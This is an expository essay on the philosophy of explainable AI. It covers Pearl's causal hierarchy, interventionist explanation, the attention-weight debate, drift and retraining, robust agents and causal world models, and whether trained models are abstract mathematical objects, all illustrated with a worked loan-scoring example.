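# The limits of causal explanation for learned machine-learning models and the aims of explainable AI

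## Learned models, causes and explanations

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are set by fitting data rather than by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate risks. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, and much of what people want from it is causal. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what led to the refusal and what would have changed it. Yet fitting relies on associations, statistical dependences between variables that need not reflect cause and effect, and critics have argued that a function built this way provides no basis for causal explanation. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one means by a cause and what one is trying to explain.

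### How a model is learned

The commonest recipe is supervised learning. As the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2022) sets out in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, whoever trains such a model has to supply a data set of pairs (x, y), where x holds the inputs for one past case and y its outcome. The trainer also picks a model class, which is a family of candidate functions, and a loss function L, which measures how far a function's output f(x) falls from the recorded y. A learning algorithm, or optimiser, then searches the family for a function with a low average loss over the k pairs in the data:

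(1/k) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It estimates the expected error on cases outside the data, which is what the trainer cares about. In a neural network, each setting of the parameters gives one function in the family, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a lender trains a model on data about its past borrowers. The inputs are income, debts and postcode, and y records whether the borrower repaid. The model estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.85. One applicant scores 0.80, so the lender refuses her.

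People chose the inputs, the family of functions and the loss, but nobody at the lender wrote a rule about postcodes. According to Freiesleben, even a model's architecture often comes from trial and error rather than knowledge of the subject. Fitting the model to data sets the parameter values. If past borrowers from some postcode defaulted more often than others with similar incomes and debts, a function that gives that postcode lower scores has a lower loss, and the optimiser will tend to find it. The reason for those defaults does not affect the calculation.

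### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. This is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. The second, intervention, concerns what would happen if someone took an action, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets X to the value x rather than observing it. Sales records alone can't answer questions at this level, because earlier price rises happened under particular circumstances and customers may react differently to a new one.

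Counterfactuals, which make up the top level, concern what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. For example, if Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, what would he be earning had he finished? Such questions are written as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two levels by time, since interventional questions typically concern the future and counterfactual ones the past. The refused applicant may well ask both whether she will get a loan next year if she clears her debts now and whether she would have got this one had she cleared them last year.

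To give such questions exact answers one needs a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model accounts for;
- a set of functions, one for each variable in V, which computes that variable's value from background variables and from other variables in V (its "parents");
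- a probability distribution over U.

An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all other functions unchanged. Let X be the sum of two dice and Y their difference. If we observe that X = 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If an observer instead misreports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, this sets X without affecting the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = P(Y = 0) = 1/6.

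In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, mistaking the survival rate among treated patients for the rate if everyone were treated would lead to deaths. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest. Treated patients survive if they have the resistance and die if they don't. In the records, about 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, so a model fitted to these records would correctly predict a higher chance of survival for a patient who took the drug. But only 25% would survive if everyone received the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The treated patients did well because most of them were resistant. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would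 have lived had they taken the drug.

Had the hospital recorded resistance, an analyst could have recovered the right figure without an experiment. The method is to take the survival rate among treated patients within each group and weight it by that group's share of the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

For the drug this gives 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25, the correct value. Pearl offers this formula for the case where Z is the only variable that affects both X and Y. He warns that with just these three variables, no pattern in the data could confirm or refute that assumption, so the analyst has to supply it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) includes the need for such extra assumptions in its description of the subject.

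Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle the questions of the levels above. More precisely, if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that the facts at a lower level determine all the facts at a higher one. In their simplest illustration, treatment and recovery look in the records like two independent tosses of a fair coin. These records fit a treatment that does nothing and, equally well, one that would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters if everyone received it. A randomised trial would distinguish these two possibilities, but even trials can leave a single case unexplained. Two further models agree on every record and every trial result, yet the probability that a patient who took the treatment and died would have survived without it is 0 in one model and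 1 in the other.

Pearl placed deep learning, the training of large neural networks, on the bottom level beside textbook curve-fitting. Some researchers objected that deep learning, unlike curve-fitting, takes pains not to fit its data too closely. Pearl's answer was that the choice of objective makes no difference so long as the system optimises some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised learning at the observational level, and puts multi-armed bandits, programs that try out actions and record what follows, one level up. (Pearl also wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before. That was a remark about the systems of January 2018, and the argument about data does not rest on it.)

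The lender's model estimates how often people with given incomes, debts and postcodes repay. Its training data alone do not show what would happen to repayment if any of those people moved house, which limits what the lender can learn about borrowers. This limit does not apply to studying the model itself, because an engineer can run it again with different inputs.

### Explaining by intervention

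Philosophers of science made a similar shift from association to intervention in their accounts of explanation. Freiesleben traces it from Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation derives an event from laws of nature, to Wesley Salmon, who held that it cites factors that make a statistical difference to the event. Critics objected that Salmon mistook association for causation, and causal accounts followed.

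The best known of these is James Woodward's interventionist account. On this view, explaining an outcome means giving a generalisation that is at least roughly accurate, yields the outcome that occurred, and correctly describes how the outcome would have differed under some intervention on its cause. In the hospital example, "she took the drug" does not explain why a resistant patient survived if she would have survived without it.

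This makes the definition of "intervention" important, because a free human action doesn't always qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two cases. In the first, barometer readings and storms are correlated because air pressure affects both. An experimenter who freely chooses to set the barometer's dial according to the air pressure will preserve the correlation, although the dial has no effect on the weather. In the second, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they may recover because being given a drug cheers them up.

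Woodward's four conditions, which define an intervention on one variable, X, with respect to another, Y, exclude such cases. Suppose a researcher assigns borrowers to districts to find out whether living in a certain postcode (X) affects repayment (Y).

1. The intervention alone must fix X. The researcher decides where the borrowers live, and their own reasons for living somewhere no longer count.
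2. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A relocation grant that borrowers can spend on their debts would break this condition, much as the placebo does.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If a borrower's secure job leads the researcher to choose the better district for that borrower, the result is worthless, for the same reason as with the barometer.
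4. The other causes of Y must keep their values, except for those that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y. A borrower's income has to stay as it was unless the new district itself changes it.

These conditions use causal terms, so the account is open to the charge of circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the account does not reduce causal claims to non-causal ones, but denies that the circularity is vicious, because one can check the conditions without already knowing whether X affects Y. Otherwise, it would be hard to see how anyone ever learned about causes from experiments. Pearl's notion of an intervention is more permissive. It replaces one equation with a constant, without specifying what, if anything, could bring about the change.

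The lender's model looks like an easy subject by the four conditions. An engineer can change the postcode, keep income and debts the same, and read the new score. No hidden common cause interferes, and the engineer can return to the original case as often as necessary, unlike a doctor whose patient has died. This assumes that changing a function's argument counts as an intervention and that the result explains something.

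### What an explanation is about

"Why was she refused?" is ambiguous even after we have settled what a cause is, because people may want different things explained. The target of explanation may be this single output of 0.80, or it may be the general way the model turns incomes, debts and postcodes into scores. Somebody else may want to know why training on these data produced a model that counts her postcode against her. An economist may take the question to be about borrowers, and explain who repays loans and why.

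Freiesleben arranges the possibilities in a grid. An explanation is either associative or causal, and it concerns either the model or the phenomenon that the model predicts. Freiesleben's own illustration is a model that predicts strokes. A physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features it relied on (reliability). An insurer wants a model that its customers can't game (robustness). A scientist is looking for unknown predictors of stroke (knowledge generation), and a patient wants to know how to lower the risk (recourse). The same four cells fit the loan:

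| Cell | Freiesleben's example of a use | Question about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Associative, model | Reliability | Do applicants from her postcode tend to get lower scores? |
| Causal, model | Robustness | Would her score change if the form showed another postcode? |
| Associative, phenomenon | Knowledge generation | Do borrowers from her postcode repay less often? |
| Causal, phenomenon | Recourse | Would she be more likely to repay if she lived elsewhere? |

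Freiesleben argues that XAI often goes wrong before the quality of an explanation is even considered, because researchers have not specified what they want to explain. A good explanation of one thing may not explain another at all, which is worse than explaining the right thing poorly. Feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to an output, is open to this confusion because a method's details, such as how it samples inputs, affect which cell of the grid it suits. The grid has no cell for training. Questions about training can also be causal, but answering them requires changing the data or the fitting procedure, for example by removing some borrowers from the records and fitting the model again.

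### The applicant's postcode

Suppose that people with the same income and debts as the loan applicant live in two districts, North and South. Those with secure jobs repay 95% of the time and those with insecure jobs 70%, whichever district they live in. Rents are lower in North, so people with insecure jobs tend to live there. They make up 60% of the group in North and 20% in South. The lender has no record of job security.

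The repayment rate is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80 in North and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 in South. A well-fitted model will return these figures. The applicant lives in North and scores 0.80, below the 0.85 that the lender requires. If she had entered a South postcode and changed nothing else, she would have scored 0.90 and the lender would have granted the loan. So "her postcode caused the refusal" is true of the model, in both Woodward's sense and the ordinary sense.

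It is false as a claim about her ability to repay. She has a secure job and a 95% chance of repaying, which would be the same if she lived in South. The model has not made a mistake by its makers' standard, since 80% of the people who match her on the three recorded inputs do repay. Unlike postcode, job security affects repayment but cannot change the score while income, debts and postcode stay the same.

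Advice that confuses these misleads the applicant. She could get the loan by moving to South, or by giving a friend's address there, but neither would make her more likely to repay. Freiesleben and co-authors call this gaming the predictor, and argue that recommendations to people a model has rejected should aim at changes that improve the real outcome. For a neighbour with an insecure job, such a change would be steadier work, though it might not affect the model's prediction.

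Different people therefore need answers to different causal questions. The lender's engineer needs to know what the model does when its inputs change, as does an official who suspects the lender of scoring applicants from one district too low. An economist who studies default needs to know about the borrowers themselves, and the model and its data are not enough for that without further assumptions. The applicant may need both kinds of answer, the first to contest the decision and the second to plan what to do next.

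## Associations that change with context and over time

A learned association can be dynamic in two senses. Its strength may depend on the other inputs, so that a postcode matters more for one applicant than for another. It may also change over time, because borrowers change or because the lender refits the model to newer data. Both make it hard to state "the effect of postcode" once and for all, but they don't rule out a causal explanation of the model, for reasons that differ between the two cases.

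### Effects that depend on the other inputs

In the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Raising x₁ by one raises the output by one when x₂ = 1 and lowers it by one when x₂ = −1. Averaging can hide the effect of x₁. If x₂ is 1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though changing x₁ changes the output in every case.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez uses this point as part of a case against scientific explanations of neural networks. Páez is criticizing a proposal to explain a network's outputs in Hempel's way, by deducing them from laws. Páez writes that the inputs to a linear system can be considered separately, but in a nonlinear system the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, and no single lawlike statement can express the relationship.

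The point has much less force against causal explanation. The single statement "Raising x₁ by one changes the output by x₂" holds exactly for every pair of inputs, which is more than Woodward's account requires. The statement has to mention x₂, but ordinary causal claims depend on circumstances too. Striking a match lights it only if oxygen is present, yet people still accept that striking matches causes fires.

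For a large network, the corresponding statement might have millions of terms, and whether anyone could understand it depends on its complexity. Context dependence alone rules out only short statements that omit the context. For a single loan applicant, the context is already fixed, so changing her postcode has one definite effect on the model's output.

All this relies on the trained network being a fixed function, which gives the same output for the same input once training stops. A chatbot may still answer the same question differently on two occasions, usually because the program picks each word at random, using probabilities that the network computes from the preceding text. The same preceding text always gives the same probabilities.

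### Attention and in-context learning

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have context dependence built into their design. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. From each list it computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices of parameters that training has set. The match between one token's query and another's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each token's value goes into the result. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the formula for this step, which engineers call attention:

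Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of components in each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

If two tokens both score 0 after the division by √dₖ, each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If they score 2 and 0, the first weight is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the second is about 0.12. If the tokens' values are 1 and −1, this change in scores raises the result from 0 to about 0.76. If a token that scores 4 then replaces the second one, the first token still scores 2, but its weight drops to about 0.12. The parameters stay the same throughout, and the network computes new weights because the text is different. It then multiplies these weights by values that also come from the text, so the calculation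 resembles x₁·x₂ on a large scale.

In-context learning is a more striking case. If a user types three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model gives the French for the fourth. If the translations are in German instead, it gives the German. The model's behaviour changes as if it had been trained on a new task, but its parameters do not change. The examples are part of the input, so the model is still one fixed function, applied to a longer text. The examples are also a cause of the answer in the interventionist sense, because changing them while keeping the fourth word the same changes the answer.

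### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are assigned to individual tokens and sum to one, so they look like an explanation of a model's output. Researchers often shade the words with high weights, and readers assume those words caused the output. If they were right, the weights would provide a short causal explanation of each output in its own context. In 2019, two teams tested this assumption by changing the weights.

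In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models for tasks such as rating film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. Most of these models used a design older than the transformer, in which a recurrent network processed the text word by word in both directions and a single attention layer weighted the results. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

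The first test ranked words by attention, by how sensitive the output was to each word (its gradient), and by how far the output moved when the word was deleted. The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With a simpler network that processes each word on its own, it rose to about 0.65 on both data sets.

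The second test changed the weights but left the rest of the trained model as it was. One negative film review scored 0.01, where 0 is the negative end of the scale, both with the original weights, which highlighted the word "waste", and with a different set that highlighted "was". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. Such results were common but not universal. For patients the model classified as diabetic, changing the weights did change the output, perhaps because a few telltale words determine the classification.

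In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted some attention weights by setting them to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model still put the text in the same class. In their recurrent models with weights on whole sentences, the decision stayed the same in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the data set, both when they deleted the highest weight and when they deleted a random one. They also deleted weights from the highest down until the decision changed, then repeated this with the weights ranked by gradient. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, which mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking for more than half of the test cases.

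Serrano and Smith still found some value in attention. The highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, and in models without an encoder, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. That fits Jain and Wallace's result for simple networks, and both teams suspected the same cause: after a recurrent network has processed a sentence, the numbers stored at "waste" also carry information about the words around it, so a high weight on that position is not the same as a high weight on the word.

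Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substituted weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the model, so putting in weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also wrote that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention provides an explanation but not necessarily the only one.

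Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival models to copy the original's outputs with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded on the IMDB data set, where one rival had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. That difference was smaller than the one Jain and Wallace had reached by changing the weights directly. On a data set of news articles, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little there. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that such data sets provide no evidence for or against using attention as an explanation.

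Wiegreffe and Pinter got their most favourable result for attention by giving the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's. The learned weights evidently pick out words that help to predict ratings, which is a fact about film reviews. The result is weaker evidence that the original model depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. They thought the rivals' success should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation.

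Researchers have not settled on one answer. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers the attention weights on the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, but also removes the sentences with the highest weights to check whether the prediction changes. Kadem and Zheng similarly recommend using the weights to form hypotheses and then testing them with interventions. They caution that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both will look unimportant.

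The 2019 experiments mostly concerned recurrent networks. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the same question in transformers. They added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax step. A bonus of 2 would lift the attention weight of one of two equally weighted tokens from 0.5 to 0.88, as in the example above. In a long text, where many tokens share the bonus, it raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Two of the four language models performed no differently, a third seemed to get worse, and in the fourth small gains and losses cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart, while the null results concern much longer distances. The largest model they tested had only about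 3 billion parameters, so it would be rash to extend the finding to much larger ones.

If attention weights often fail as explanations, that is itself a causal discovery. Someone who changes the weights, holds everything else constant and sees no change in the output has learned that the output did not depend on them over that range. (Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, also reads the 2019 experiments as interventions, but argues that networks are too complex for properly surgical ones.)

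### Drift and retraining

Change over time raises a different problem, because a model explained last year may no longer be in use. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, distinguish data drift, in which the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x), changes. Either may lead an operator to retrain the model.

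Suppose rents in the loan applicant's city even out over the following year. People with insecure jobs no longer cluster in North, and they now make up 30% of her group in both districts. The repayment rate in each is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.875. The lender refits the model, which now gives North and South the same score, above the lender's threshold of 0.85. "A North postcode lowers the score" was true of last year's model but not of this one. If the applicant moved to South in the meantime to improve her chances, she paid for a move that gives her no advantage under the new model.

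The claim that her postcode caused last year's refusal is still true, because it is about the old model. Anyone who kept a copy of that model can check it. Such explanations need a date, or preferably a version number, but many other causal claims need a date too. For example, the price of bread in 1788 had causes, even though bread prices work differently now.

Retraining of this kind is a known risk for advice based on models. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes Ferrario and Loi's study of cases in which a person learns what to change to get a better decision, but an update to the model then makes the advice invalid. They call these "unfortunate counterfactual events". Advice can also become invalid when the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) imagine a refused borrower, Alice, who is advised to get a degree.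 This takes years, during which incomes and debts keep changing. In their simulations the classifier never changed, but the advice failed more often when the trend in the data was stronger, even for methods designed to be robust to uncertainty about the borrower.

At a hospital in Southampton, the explanation of a model's predictions changed when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Duckworth and colleagues trained the model on 40,309 visits to the hospital's emergency department to predict which patients would be admitted. They tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from its first weeks. The chance that the model would rank a random admitted patient above a random discharged one fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.826. The team also used SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides each prediction among the inputs, to track which inputs counted most. In the pandemic's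 first weeks, breathing rate and mode of arrival became relatively more important, while the patient's complaint and number of existing conditions became less so.

Nobody had retrained this model, so it was the same function in April 2020 as in 2019, and only the patients were different. For instance, fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so whether a patient arrived by ambulance or on foot became a better guide to who would be admitted. A ranking of inputs by average importance depends on both the model and the population, and it can go out of date when either changes. A change in the population can even reverse an input's average effect. In the function x₁·x₂, if x₂ is 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, raising x₁ by one raises the output by 0.8 on average, but if those proportions are reversed, it lowers the output by 0.8. Statements about a single case don't have this weakness,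 because the model's output for a given patient would change with breathing rate in the same way in either year.

### What adapting to change requires

In the loan example, the association between postcode and repayment vanished within a year, but the effect of a secure job did not change. A lender who understood that effect could have worked out the new scores from the news about rents, without waiting for a new set of defaults. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of the claim that any system which copes well with such changes must have learned something about causes.

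Their "agent" is anything that chooses a decision based on what it observes, so a classifier counts. The agent's environment consists of a set of variables, a graph of which ones directly affect which, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. A utility function rates the results, and the agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. A shift is an intervention on the environment. If an agent makes the best decision after every shift in a certain large set, then for almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is at most a small amount δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate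 causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such shift.

The lender's decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a repaid loan earns 3 and a default costs 17, so lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment exceeds 0.85. Someone announces a lottery that will give all borrowers secure jobs with probability q and insecure jobs otherwise. The repayment rate will be 0.95q + 0.70(1 − q), so a perfect lender refuses when q is below 0.6 and lends when it is above. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the two repayment rates can get one equation for the rates from this switching point. A second lottery gives everyone a secure job with probability r and otherwise forces everyone to default. The lender now switches at r ≈ 0.895, so the observer can calculate the rate for secure jobs as 0.85/0.895 ≈ 0.95, and the first equation then gives 0.70 for insecure jobs. Richens and Everitt's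 proof uses switching points like these throughout the graph. They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how its accuracy depended on the agent's regret.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent has to cope with all mixtures of "local" interventions on all the variables in its environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
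- The agent knows which shift has happened. Richens and Everitt reply that unannounced shifts would be harder to handle, so whatever the easier task requires, the harder one requires as well.
- The best decision differs between at least some versions of the environment. Otherwise one fixed habit would do for all of them.
- The decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. Predicting whether someone will repay qualifies if the prediction leaves the borrower's behaviour alone, but steering a robot does not.

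Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the last condition, which mainly simplified the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a successor that, judging by its title, does so, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Richens, Everitt and two co-authors later studied general agents instead of robust ones in *General agents contain world models* (2025). *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also examines what an agent must know to make good decisions under uncertainty.

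The lender's model is far from being such an agent. It has no input for news about rents, and its scores go wrong when rents change. An agent that needs causal knowledge may also have no way to get it. Bareinboim and colleagues showed that records alone almost never determine the causal structure. Richens and Everitt note that when the training data don't determine it, an agent can neither learn that structure nor adapt to every shift. Their theorem also doesn't cover in-context learning, which they class as a change of task, because the shifts it considers change only the environment. An agent that met every condition would have learned the causes of repayment, but an engineer would still have to experiment on the agent to find out how it arrived at its decisions.

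## Whether a trained model is a mathematical object without causes

If a trained model is a function, it is hard to say what an engineer has changed by entering a different postcode on the loan form and reading off the new score, even though this seems to be an experiment. The function gives 0.80 for a North postcode and 0.90 for a South one, even if nobody ever fills in a form. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, concludes that explanations of learned models are not strictly causal and that philosophers should instead compare them with explanations in mathematics.

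### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. A learned model approximates a mathematical function.
2. A learned model is software, and software is an abstract object, distinct from any machine that runs it.
3. Abstract objects have no causes or effects.

The first two are separate reasons for thinking that models are abstract. The third leads from their abstractness to the conclusion, and Buijsman mostly assumes it. Buijsman's reasoning doesn't depend on a model's size, and implies that even a formula with two parameters has no causes in it. Grimsley also prefers non-causal explanations of neural networks, but only because large networks are so complex.

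In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that causal processes take place inside a trained network, and that no network is too complex to explain. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. They apply Wesley Salmon's later account of explanation, in which a causal process, such as a sound wave, carries a mark or its own structure continuously through space and time. A causal interaction occurs where such processes meet and change each other. They count feeding the image into the first layer and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between layers as causal interactions.

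It is easier to accept that the chip has causes and effects than that the layers do, because voltages travel through space, while a multiplication, considered as arithmetic, has no location. Erasmus and colleagues grant that one could give an explanation in terms of circuits, but they prefer to stop at nodes and layers unless something about the classification depends on the hardware. Buijsman accepts that running a model is a causal process, but replies that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the function, not the chip. The two sides disagree more about what "the model" is than about what happens in the machine.

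Training does select a function, as the first premise says, but describing something with a function doesn't make it one. Astronomers describe the moon's position as a function of time, and the moon still causes tides. A learned model differs from the moon because its makers were trying to obtain a function, and the hardware that computes it is interchangeable. The lender can move its model to a new server without changing any scores. This is a good reason to leave the hardware out of most explanations, but a weaker reason to say that nothing in those explanations is a cause.

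In *Software Is an Abstract Artifact*, Irmak argues for the second premise by elimination. Software can't be a particular run of a program, because switching off the computer ends the run without destroying Windows 7. It can't be a particular copy, because the program survives when someone breaks the disc. It can't be the code, because Firefox has different code for Windows and the Mac. Nor can it be the algorithm, the sequence of steps a program carries out, because updates change the algorithm without turning the program into another one. Irmak concludes that software is an abstract artefact, which people create much as composers create music. It has no location in space, and it stops existing only when its authors, its copies, its runs and all memories of it have gone.

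This helps Buijsman less than one might expect, because mathematical functions don't come into existence or change. A learned model therefore can't be both a function and a thing of this kind. When the lender refitted its model after rents evened out, it obtained a different function, but its staff would probably say that they had updated the same software. Irmak also bases the account on how programmers and users ordinarily talk, and they treat software as a cause when they say, for example, that an update crashed their computers.

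Wiggershaus (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that "program" is an umbrella term for several things, some abstract and some concrete. "The lender's model" might similarly mean the mathematical function, the file of parameters on a disk, or the process that ran on a server on the day of the refusal. Of these, only the function clearly has no causes or effects.

The third premise depends on what "abstract" means, and *Time, Causation, and Abstract Objects* reports little consensus about that. Some philosophers define abstract objects as those that stand in no causal relations, which makes the premise true by definition. Others define them as objects without a location in space and time, in which case the premise needs an argument. Irmak requires only that they have no location in space, since software begins to exist at a particular time. But if creating something means causing it to exist,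 then either nobody creates software or some abstract objects have causes. *The Problem of Creation and Abstract Artifacts* avoids this choice by treating creation as a non-causal kind of dependence, but notes that a common response is to accept that abstract objects can take part in causal relations.

A more basic difficulty is that a function has no actual input. It pairs every possible form with a score, and none of these pairs is more real than the rest. North is the actual input because somebody entered it and a server processed it. The refusal is also an event, so anyone who wants to explain it is asking about a concrete run, and both sides agree that runs have causes. But a calculation answers the question "Why does this function give 0.80 for North?", so the comparison with mathematics fits that question well.

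The two questions can have different answers if a machine malfunctions. Suppose a memory fault changes another applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.80, and the applicant is refused as a result. Studying the function would never reveal that cause. Buijsman acknowledges that the run and the abstract model agree only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works, and treats this condition as evidence that they are different things. They are different, but a refused applicant needs to know about the run.

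### Dependence without causes

Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, in which one thing would have been different if another had been, whether or not the link is causal. A model's output depends in this way on its input, and the learned function depends on the training data and the optimiser. For example, some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the faces in their training data were light-skinned. Making the data more representative greatly reduced the gap, so the imbalance in the original data explains why the gap was so large rather than much smaller.

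Woodward's four conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y use the word "cause" throughout. Buijsman removes the word and checks whether changes to a model still satisfy the conditions. The table applies the reworded conditions to the applicant's postcode and to the share of darker-skinned faces in the training data.

| Condition without "cause" | Changing the postcode | Changing the share of darker-skinned faces |
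|---|---|---|
| The change sets X | The engineer enters "South" | The developers choose the images |
| X no longer depends on what usually sets it | The entry stays "South" wherever the applicant lives | The share no longer reflects which photographs were easy to collect |
| The change affects Y only through X | The new entry can affect the score only through the function | True if the size of the data set stays the same |
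| The change is unrelated to anything else on which Y depends | Income and debts stay the same | The optimiser and its settings stay the same |

Buijsman judges that models can meet all four conditions, and for inputs this is easy. Training data need more care, with the same precautions as in any experiment. If developers add 10,000 darker-skinned faces, they also enlarge the data set, which could improve accuracy by itself. They can avoid this by replacing existing images. Training also usually starts from random parameter values, so two models may differ even if their data are identical. To rule out luck, the developers have to reuse the same starting values or repeat the comparison many times.

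Counterfactuals are harder to make sense of in pure mathematics. Since 2 + 2 could not have been 5, it is unclear what someone should imagine when supposing that it were. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, argue that the usual procedure still works. To decide whether a bottle would have broken if Suzy hadn't thrown a rock, people hold the past fixed, suppose that she didn't throw, and follow the consequences. The procedure goes wrong when too much is held fixed. If 5 + 7 were 13 and the rest of arithmetic stayed the same, 12 would equal 13, so 0 would equal 1 and all numbers would be equal. Drawing that conclusion is as silly as concluding that green would be blue if John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one.

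Baron and colleagues' main example is cicadas with a 13-year life cycle. A 14-year cicada would coincide with predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, whereas a 13-year cicada coincides only with those with cycles of 1 or 13 years, because 13 is prime. Baron and colleagues ask what would happen if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. They suppose that 2 × 6 is 13 and leave as much of the rest of mathematics as possible unchanged. Predators with cycles of 2 and 6 years would then coincide with 13-year cicadas, so a 13-year cycle would be less of an advantage.

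In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), the same three philosophers extend the theory to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. On their account, "If A were true, B would be true" holds if some world where both are true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and B is false. These worlds may be impossible ones.

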